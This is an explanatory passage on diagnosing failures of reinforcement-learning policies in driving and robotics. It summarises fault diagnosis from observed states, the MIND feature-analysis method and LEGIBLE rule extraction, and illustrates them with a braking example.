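A correct decision can also fail because the car doesn't carry it out. *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems* (Natan, Stern and Kalech, 2026) defines a diagnosis problem for such cases, given the policy, a simulator and the states observed during the run. If these observations are too unlikely under the policy and the simulator, at least one action must have failed, and the task is to identify which.

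In a deterministic setting, comparing each observed state with the predicted one is enough to tell whether the fault lies in the policy or in how its actions were carried out. If the policy commands braking at 8 m/s² from 30 m/s, the speed should be 29.2 m/s a tenth of a second later. If the log still shows 30 m/s, the fault is in the brakes rather than the policy. Random traffic, missing log entries and intermittent faults make the cause harder to identify.

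This method applies to few of the crashes that a fuzzer finds, because in a simulator without injected faults, every action has its normal effect. The observations always match the prediction, so there is nothing to diagnose. The method is useful when a tester repeats a simulated crash on a real car and needs to know whether the car crashed for the same reason. Natan and colleagues provide thousands of faulty runs from seven simple tasks, such as Taxi and Pong, for testing diagnosis methods. They include no driving task and report no results from a diagnosis method.

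#### Why the policy chose the wrong action

The policy should have braked at 1.1 s, but the network may not have detected the stationary car, or may have detected it and misjudged the distance. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) present MIND, a method of looking for such causes inside the network. MIND separates the activations of a robot's policy into features and links each one to something recognisable, such as the robot's position, movement or surroundings. The researchers then strengthen or weaken a feature and observe how the robot's actions change. Pang and colleagues' detector can flag an unusual pattern, but it can't show what the pattern stands for.

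A tester without access to the network can look for rules in the policy's behaviour instead. *Testing and Improving RL Policies via Rule Learning*, by Lopez-Miguel, Tappler and Bartocci, describes LEGIBLE, which extracts rules from a policy's decisions, generalises them using knowledge of the task and forces the policy to follow them. Suppose a driving policy slows down for cyclists on the right, and LEGIBLE generalises this rule to cyclists on either side. If the policy crashes less often when forced to follow the general rule, it had probably never learned to slow down for cyclists on the left.
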